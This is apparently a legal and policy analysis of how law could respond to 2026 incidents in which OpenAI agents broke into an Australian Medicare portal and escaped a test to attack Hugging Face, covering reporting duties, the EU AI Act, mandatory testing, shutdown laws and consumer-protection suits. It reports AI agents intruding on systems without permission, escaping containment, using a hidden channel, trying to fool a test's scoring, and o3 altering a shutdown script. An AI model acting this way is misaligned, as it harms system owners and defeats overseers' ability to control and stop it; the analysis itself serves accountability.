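Victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges only after they find out that something happened. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, found out about a break-in by one of OpenAI's agents when the company emailed the agency 83 days later. Lawmakers in several places have written or proposed duties for developers that apply even if nobody sues, such as reporting incidents, letting outsiders test a model, or keeping a working way to shut it down.

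### OpenAI's agents on Australian government websites

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

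The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline could have shortened only part of the delay.

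| Period in 2026 | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they run |
| From OpenAI's record until its email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | One official recipient for such reports |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. Five days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologising for the access and for its handling of the response. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company had named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state government websites.

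On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon told the committee, "We should have handled our responsibilities better. We are sorry" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

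Kwon also agreed that the Medicare break-in might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This is the best argument for putting a reporting duty on developers. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly put the duty on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. These laws also usually apply only to personal information, and OpenAI believes its agent took none.

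OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, added that his company would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, so that claim is untested in Australia.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It creates no reporting rule and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, although a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026),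 presented mandatory reporting as settled policy. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check how well the recommendations fit what went wrong.

The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI agents could remove the need to find a guilty employee, which makes American hacking law so hard to apply. Like Ohm's proposal, it would have to define the agent's act by conduct alone.

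### Three reporting laws

After researchers exposed the agents' posts on the German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that no established standard governs what developers should disclose about such behaviour, CTech reported. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were already in force, and New York had passed the RAISE Act. All three laws impose reporting duties on developers of the most powerful models, though the AI Act also covers many other AI systems and the businesses that use them.

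| Law and stage | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Catastrophic harm, death or injury after loss of control or theft of a model, or certain deception by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (signed, in force from January 2027) | Largely the same as SB 53 | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
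| EU AI Act (reporting duty in force since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | A "serious incident", such as death, serious property damage or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare break-in. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The remaining ground for reporting is that a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare agent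 broke into someone else's server, and OpenAI has not described it as deceiving anyone at the company.

The Hugging Face incident comes closer to being reportable. The agents used a hidden channel and tried to fool the scoring system in a test designed to measure hacking skills, not deception. California's attorney general could argue that OpenAI had to report this. OpenAI could answer that cheating on a test falls far short of a catastrophe, and a court might well agree.

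SB 53 does not exempt internal testing. It also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal weak containment before anything escapes, but the developers write them and decide how serious the risk is.

New York's RAISE Act shows how much a reporting duty depends on the law's definition of an incident. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, reportable incidents included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The incident also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but a state lawyer could have argued that a break-in at a government agency did so. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought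 it much closer to California's law. This gave developers nearly the same rules in both states, but it removed the wording that best fitted the 2026 incidents.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also fits the Medicare case badly. The break-in disrupted no critical infrastructure, and no serious damage to property has been reported. A code of practice that accompanies the Act fits better, because it asks developers to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and explicitly includes cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They could still dispute whether a breach was serious and whether a break-in on an Australian server concerns the EU.

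If each deadline had applied and had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, by 17 August under the European code and by 27 August under California's law. It wrote on 10 September. However, none of the required reports would have gone to Services Australia. California's emergency office may pass reports to other American authorities, but the statute does not require the developer to notify the organisation whose computers its model entered.

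A better trigger for reporting these incidents would be a model entering someone else's computer system without permission. The developer would have to tell the system's owner within a few days, and a regulator as well if the incident revealed a wider danger. OpenAI would struggle to argue that this is impractical, since by October it had already informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

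Developers could object that early reports are often wrong. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its first explanation of its own break-ins within weeks. A deadline of a few days can work if the first notice covers only what the agent reached and when, and leaves the explanation for later. Regulators might also receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the serious ones. This is a good reason to exclude cases where agents only read public web pages, as OpenAI's agents did on the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

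A duty that begins on discovery can also discourage a company from looking. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day in the autumn to review about 50 petabytes of old data, and a company that did no such review would have had far less to report. California's maximum penalty for a violation equals about two days of that spending. A higher penalty for failing to report would not solve this, because a company that never looked has not withheld anything. Lawmakers would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

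Aviation regulators deal with the same problem by rewarding disclosure. American pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential programme that NASA has run since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Under a similar scheme for AI, regulators could waive fines for incidents that companies report promptly, and victims would keep their right to sue.

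Reporting laws would also require companies to answer questions they can now ignore. A member of Congress acting alone cannot compel an answer. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office asked OpenAI how often in the past year a model it used internally had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. The office also complained that OpenAI had mentioned earlier activities in May and June in its first reply but had declined to describe or count them.

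### The European inquiries and the research exemption

Euronews reported that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to this kind of testing.

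The argument depends on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model not meant for release, so on a plain reading the Act did not cover that model's actions. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because researchers could hardly meet every requirement for a finished product while still building it.

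The Commission could reply, among other things, that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, and that Hugging Face's servers were real. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI intended its test to run in a simulation, and the agents left it, so the definition fits an escape poorly.

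A better reply is that the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. A developer testing a model it already sells in Europe must still assess and reduce serious risks under the Act for as long as the model is in use. The Commission also says that, for the most powerful models, these duties begin with the main training run. Developers can argue that the Commission's reading cannot override the text of Article 2(8), and only the EU's courts can settle this.

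The exemption therefore looks strong for a research model that never leaves the company and weak for a model already on sale. This is awkward for safety, because unreleased models are usually more capable and often run with fewer safeguards. Even where the exemption applies, testing must comply with other EU law, including the national laws against hacking that a 2013 directive requires.

The Commission can request documents, run its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's sale. These powers could matter more than a fine, because a regulator with a legal right to information can choose its own questions, whereas OpenAI set the scope of METR's review in August.

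### Mandatory testing

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want the American government to do some of the testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on 29 September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and the model's parameters. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

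The bill requires developers to take part in testing but sets no score a model must reach, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that performed alarmingly. The department would report its findings to Congress, with a plan for permanent rules. The Senate negotiators' unpublished draft of September 2026 would go further and let the government block a model.

Compulsory testing has a clear advantage over testing that companies arrange themselves, because the developer cannot pick the tester, limit the questions or edit the report. The Department of Energy also runs laboratories used to working with nuclear secrets. But a second copy of a model's parameters gives thieves another target, and incidents can happen in government tests too, as one did with Mythos 5 in Britain.

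The bill's checks would also come too late to prevent some incidents. The bill would stop a developer from releasing a model that had skipped the programme, but the Medicare agent was an unreleased internal OpenAI system. To prevent similar incidents, the government would have to check containment before developers began their own dangerous tests. That would be more intrusive and would require inspectors who could keep up with test environments that change every few weeks.

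Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic risks on 7 October 2026. It would be unenforceable until Congress turned it into a bill and passed it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a Secure AI Development Act. In 2024, he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure AI Act, which would have set up a database for voluntary reports of AI security incidents but did not become law. Because reporting would have been voluntary, OpenAI would have been as free to wait before reporting an incident as it was in August. The Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, provides for audits.

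### Keeping a way to stop a model

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow orders to shut down a model, with penalties of up to $20 million, twenty times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. A leading developer could still lose less by paying the penalty than by taking its main product offline for a month, so a daily penalty, like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would put more pressure on a company that refused to obey.

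Shutting down a model involves different steps for different systems. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, engineers can end the running programs, cancel the agents' passwords and cut their network connections. These steps may not undo what an agent has already done. Stopping Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 systems that had installed it.

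The switch also has to work without the model's cooperation. In experiments published in 2025, Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and warned them that a script would soon shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the script to prevent the shutdown, and in a small share of runs it did so even after being explicitly told to allow it. These were artificial, harmless tests, but they are a good reason to put the switch in hardware or account controls that the model cannot reach.

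The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down the copies that other people run. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. A law that extended this requirement to every copy would in effect ban publication of the models it covered. Supporters of strict rules might accept such a ban for the most dangerous models, but legislators should decide on it openly, not impose it as a side effect of a shutdown rule.

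A working shutdown switch would have done little about the incidents of 2026, because nobody would have used it in time. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack on Hugging Face only after the victim had announced it, and the company recorded the Medicare break-in weeks after the agent had finished. A shutdown duty is most useful in a long-running emergency, for example if agents keep spreading from one network to another and officials can see it happening. For shorter incidents, automatic limits on what an agent may connect to would help more.

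Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and software firms rely on might cause more damage than the fault that prompted the order. A well-drafted statute would let officials start with the narrowest measure that works, such as suspending one testing programme or removing the model's internet access. It would also give the company a quick hearing before a judge, which could take place after the shutdown if the danger is urgent.

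### The Joint Commitment

The Trump administration has relied on promises so far. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The four-point plan is built around independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Unlike a constitution, the commitment cannot be enforced in court.

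On 3 December, company leaders and the heads of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the commitment's four main goals. The accord is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

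If a company misses a deadline, it owes no fine and nobody gains a right to sue. The White House could publicly criticise it or favour its competitors for government contracts, and customers might leave. That pressure is real but depends on who holds office and how much they care. The precedent is poor, since the companies kept only about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

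Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly argue that they move faster than legislation. The signatories agreed on their first deadlines about two months after signing, while New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. The companies can also revise their promises as they learn what works. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing the most powerful models unanswered.

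An auditor that a company hires, pays and can replace has reasons to go easy on the company. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but American law requires public companies to have an audit, a public board inspects the firms that audit them, and misled investors can sometimes sue. The Joint Commitment has no comparable backing. The public would learn much more from an audit if the auditor could choose which tests to examine, read the internal logs and publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

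SB 53 offers a way to combine the two approaches. The largest developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and California can seek penalties from any that do not follow theirs. Congress could do the same with the Joint Commitment by requiring each signatory to publish a plan for carrying out the four points and making it unlawful not to follow that plan. The companies could still choose their methods, but they would have a reason to publish less ambitious plans.

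### Warning the police about dangerous users

Canada has debated a duty to report the behaviour of users rather than models. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. After the shooting, Canadian politicians argued over whether the law, rather than the company, should determine when police are told.

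The closest legal model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. Jones* (1999) that even a lawyer's confidential files may lose their protection if they reveal a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. Canadian privacy law also lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The proposal would require a warning, which these rules mostly just permit.

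Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a chatbot company knows most of its millions of users only through what they type. As an invented example, suppose 50 of a company's 50 million users are planning serious violence, and its software flags 40 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. If the company reported everyone flagged, the police would receive the names of about 5,000 harmless people along with the 40 dangerous ones, or about 125 for each real threat. If human reviewers removed 90% of the false alarms and kept all the real threats, the police would still receive the names of about 500 harmless people.

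Many of the people reported to the police would be novelists, angry teenagers or people in a mental-health crisis, for whom a visit from an armed officer can be dangerous. Other users would stop confiding in a chatbot, including some whom it might have directed to help. A legal penalty for failing to report would make this worse, because a company that fears punishment only for missed threats will report almost anything.

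A narrower duty could keep part of the benefit. It might apply only after a trained person has read the conversation and found a specific threat against identifiable people, and the company might hand over only the relevant messages unless a judge approves more. It would also need to protect companies that make an honest mistake, whether by reporting when they shouldn't or by failing to report when they should. If the banned conversations with the Tumbler Ridge attacker described violence without a target or a date, a rule narrow enough to protect other users might not have led to a warning.

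## Unfair and deceptive practices under existing consumer law

Officials have begun to use existing consumer-protection law against AI companies, whereas a duty to warn the police would need a new statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Each state has a similar law, enforced by its attorney general, and most states also let consumers sue. The federal ban already covers many practices, and Senator Blackburn's draft would add breaches of a chatbot developer's duty of care.

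### The test for deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement in 1983. It has to show three things:

1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead.
2. Consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would have been likely to misunderstand.
3. The claim or omission was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

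The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, or that any particular customer relied on its claim. People who sue under state law often have to show that they relied on it.

When a company advertises safety and later admits an incident, an enforcer would still have to show that the incident contradicted something the company had told consumers. The hypothetical claims below show how much the result depends on a claim's wording.

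| What the company advertised | What it later admits | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Staff missed warning signs | Probably not, because the claim is too vague to check |
| "We monitor all our agents while they run" | It did not monitor its hacking tests | Yes, if customers cared about this |
| "We test every model before release" | It tested the model for two days | Possibly, if customers would have expected more |
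| "Our chatbot directs teenagers in crisis to a helpline" | It often fails to do so | Very probably |

Materiality is the main difficulty with break-ins. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares whether it handles talk of suicide safely. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails may not care how well OpenAI contains a research model it will never sell. A bank deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its systems would care a great deal, so an enforcer would do better to look at what OpenAI told business customers.

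A company's silence can also be deceptive, but usually only if it makes something the company said misleading. If OpenAI had been assuring customers that its agents stayed within their limits while saying nothing about the German wiki, its silence would be a serious problem for the company. Without such an assurance, the FTC would have a much weaker case.

### Unfairness, and whether a hacked company is a consumer

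Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC use this test against a hotel group after hackers stole guests' payment details, allegedly because the group's computer security was poor.

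The Hugging Face incident fits unfairness better than deception, because Hugging Face's clean-up costs did not come from relying on an advertisement. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided a test it did not know about, although OpenAI might argue that better security would have kept the agents out.

Whether a practice's benefits outweigh its harm depends heavily on how the enforcer defines the practice. The FTC should win on this point if it defines the practice as "running hacking tests without the monitoring system the company already had", because the only benefit is a small saving. If it instead chooses "developing more capable AI", a court would have to weigh the break-ins against everything people use AI for, and the outcome would be far less certain.

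The FTC Act does not define "consumer". In *FTC v. Neovi* (2009), a federal court in California ruled against a website that let users create cheques without properly checking that they owned the bank accounts. Many of the victims were account holders who had never dealt with the site, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2010. A person can therefore count as an injured consumer without being the company's customer. Courts have also let the FTC protect small businesses and nonprofits. Hugging Face, which investors valued at $4.5 billion in 2023, less obviously qualifies as a consumer, but the Act's wording does not clearly exclude it.

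Winning that argument would not directly get Hugging Face any money. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a victim cannot sue under it or make the agency act.

### The FTC's inquiries

The first of two FTC inquiries concerns children. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It also asked how they profit from users' engagement, how they approve characters, and what they tell parents about the risks. The FTC (2025) used its power to carry out studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", so it was not accusing the companies of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The agency ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

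The second inquiry could lead to a lawsuit. The FTC opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that it requested marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators are considering whether the companies deceived consumers, since they would then need to compare the companies' advertising with what happened.

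On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A demand for testimony is not a finding that a company broke the law.

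Unlike the House members who wrote to OpenAI in August, the FTC can ask a federal court to order a company to answer.

### The attorneys general

In August 2025, more than 40 state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. A similar group wrote again in December about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions, and asked for independent audits, with auditors free to publish their findings without the company's approval. The letters created no new duties, but a company that has received one will find it harder to claim that it did not know of the danger. After the Hugging Face incident, more than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. States often take that step before deciding whether to sue.

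Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. On 28 September, he asked the court to bar the company and Sam Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

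After Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) gives only the timing of the statement, so it doesn't show that Florida prompted the pause. OpenAI may have stopped earlier for its own reasons.

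Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, the Associated Press reports in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

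The claim about testing fits the deception test best, because the states can compare what OpenAI said with its records. The allegations about rogue agents, also in the suits, fit less well unless the states can show that consumers would have acted differently if they had known. Timing is also a problem because, according to the Associated Press, all the allegations may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. The states could still seek penalties for past conduct, but a court will want evidence of a continuing danger before it issues an order covering future conduct.

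The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No one knows how to prove that a model meets this condition, so the order would either ban the work outright or leave a judge to decide what "aligned" means. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. That ruling does not bind state courts, but their judges also expect injunctions to be specific. An order to keep hacking tests off the internet would be much easier to enforce.

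### A suit built on executives' warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). One of their lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had sued OpenAI six weeks earlier over the Hugging Face break-in.

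The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
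- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own leaders as evidence that the danger is real. Sam Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has talked of "civilization destruction".

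These quotations vary in value as evidence. Altman's remark is eleven years old and does not concern a particular model, and Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things would go well. Anthropic's latest filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission is more useful to the nonprofits. In it, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and companies can face penalties for misleading investors in these filings.

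The warnings help most with the claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a community. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Executives' statements could likewise prove what AI companies knew. But lead paint was already poisoning children, while the worst harms in the new complaint have not happened.

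The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private claimants to have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI risks. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The argument is harder to make for the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four, if it would have worked on AI risks anyway.

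A judge might also decline to decide the case. California courts sometimes refuse to issue orders under this law when that would mean setting policy for a whole industry, which they consider a job for legislators or regulators. An order freezing the work of five leading AI companies would seem to do that. A judge could more easily address the last two practices on the list, by forbidding specific ways of running agents without deciding whether anyone should build advanced AI.

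A court order would avoid one legal problem with a voluntary halt, because antitrust law does not stop competitors from obeying a judge. An antitrust suit filed in September claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

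### Fast to start, with little for victims

Consumer law has let officials act while Congress is still debating. The FTC issued its subpoenas three months after the Hugging Face break-in. The law's general wording also covers conduct that nobody foresaw when legislators wrote it. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer and product-liability law can do much to hold them accountable. He has an interest in saying so, but the number of pending cases supports the view that these laws can be used quickly. None of the 2026 suits described here has yet produced a ruling that a company broke these laws.

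The FTC has limited power to recover money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual court procedure to do so. The remaining procedure is slower and applies only to dishonest or fraudulent conduct. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 largely for breaking such an order.

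In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom, the video-calling company, of advertising end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from accessing users' meetings, while keeping the encryption keys itself. The settlement required Zoom to improve its security but not to pay any money. Users later got $85 million from Zoom through a private class action. Hugging Face was not misled in this way, so a similar suit would not help it.

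States can usually seek penalties for a first offence, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. For example, a company might show a false safety claim to 100,000 residents in 20 advertisements. With a hypothetical penalty of $10,000 per violation, the maximum is $200,000 if the court counts each advertisement and $1 billion if it counts each resident. Penalties normally go to the state. Settlements can be large. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to end claims by nearly every state, though it faced far more states than OpenAI does so far.

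The FTC's enforcement also changes with its leadership. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, for allegedly helping users to produce fake reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's plan for AI. In July 2026 it sought comments on a proposed policy about chatbots' alleged political bias, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force. Anthropic has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. The subpoena to OpenAI is evidence that the FTC has not singled Anthropic out, but Anthropic has quarrelled with the government and has reason to worry about an agency this close to the White House.

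The suits may also discourage companies from talking openly about danger. In principle, a clear warning helps a company defend against a deception claim, because warned customers are harder to mislead. But in a nuisance or negligence claim, the same warning helps to prove that the company knew of the risk. Securities law limits how guarded companies can be, because those selling shares have to disclose serious risks. It does not require them to publish research or invite outside reviewers, and the FTC's reported plan to request information from METR could make companies more reluctant to do either.

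Most American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in court. Lawmakers could similarly protect incident reports that AI companies file promptly. But in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found that the medical laws did not reduce malpractice claims. Protecting incident reports would also deprive victims of some of their best evidence.

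## Proving what caused the harm

A legally sound claim can still fail for lack of proof. An injured person usually has to prove both that the model's output caused the injury and that a fault by the company, or a defect in its product, caused the output. A family suing over a teenager's suicide may struggle to prove either. Hugging Face would have little trouble with the first, since its attack log recorded what the agents did, but it would still have to connect the break-in to a particular failure at OpenAI. A no-fault rule such as New Jersey's A5607 would remove only the second requirement.

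### Whether the output caused the injury

A court has to decide whether an exposure harmed a particular person, but medical studies compare groups of people. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, distinguishes general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a disease, from specific causation, which is whether it caused the disease in that person. When a claimant has little evidence besides group figures, many courts move from general to specific causation by asking whether the exposure more likely than not caused the injury.

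Suppose that 4 in 10,000 teenagers who do not use a certain chatbot harm themselves in a given year. The table gives two possible rates for otherwise similar teenagers who use it. All the figures are invented.

| | 6 in 10,000 users | 10 in 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the chatbot | 4 | 4 |
| Extra cases | 2 | 6 |
| Chatbot's share of users' cases | 33% | 60% |
| One user's claim, on these figures alone | Fails | Succeeds |
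| Among 1 million users: injuries the chatbot caused | 200 | 600 |
| Among 1 million users: injuries the company pays for, if everyone sues | 0 | 1,000 |

The chatbot's share of the injuries passes 50% once using it more than doubles the injury rate. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a legal blog, lists American decisions that apply or discuss this threshold, several of them about breast implants. The rule is crude. In the last two rows, the company pays nothing for the 200 injuries it caused at the lower rate, while at the higher rate it also pays for 400 it did not cause.

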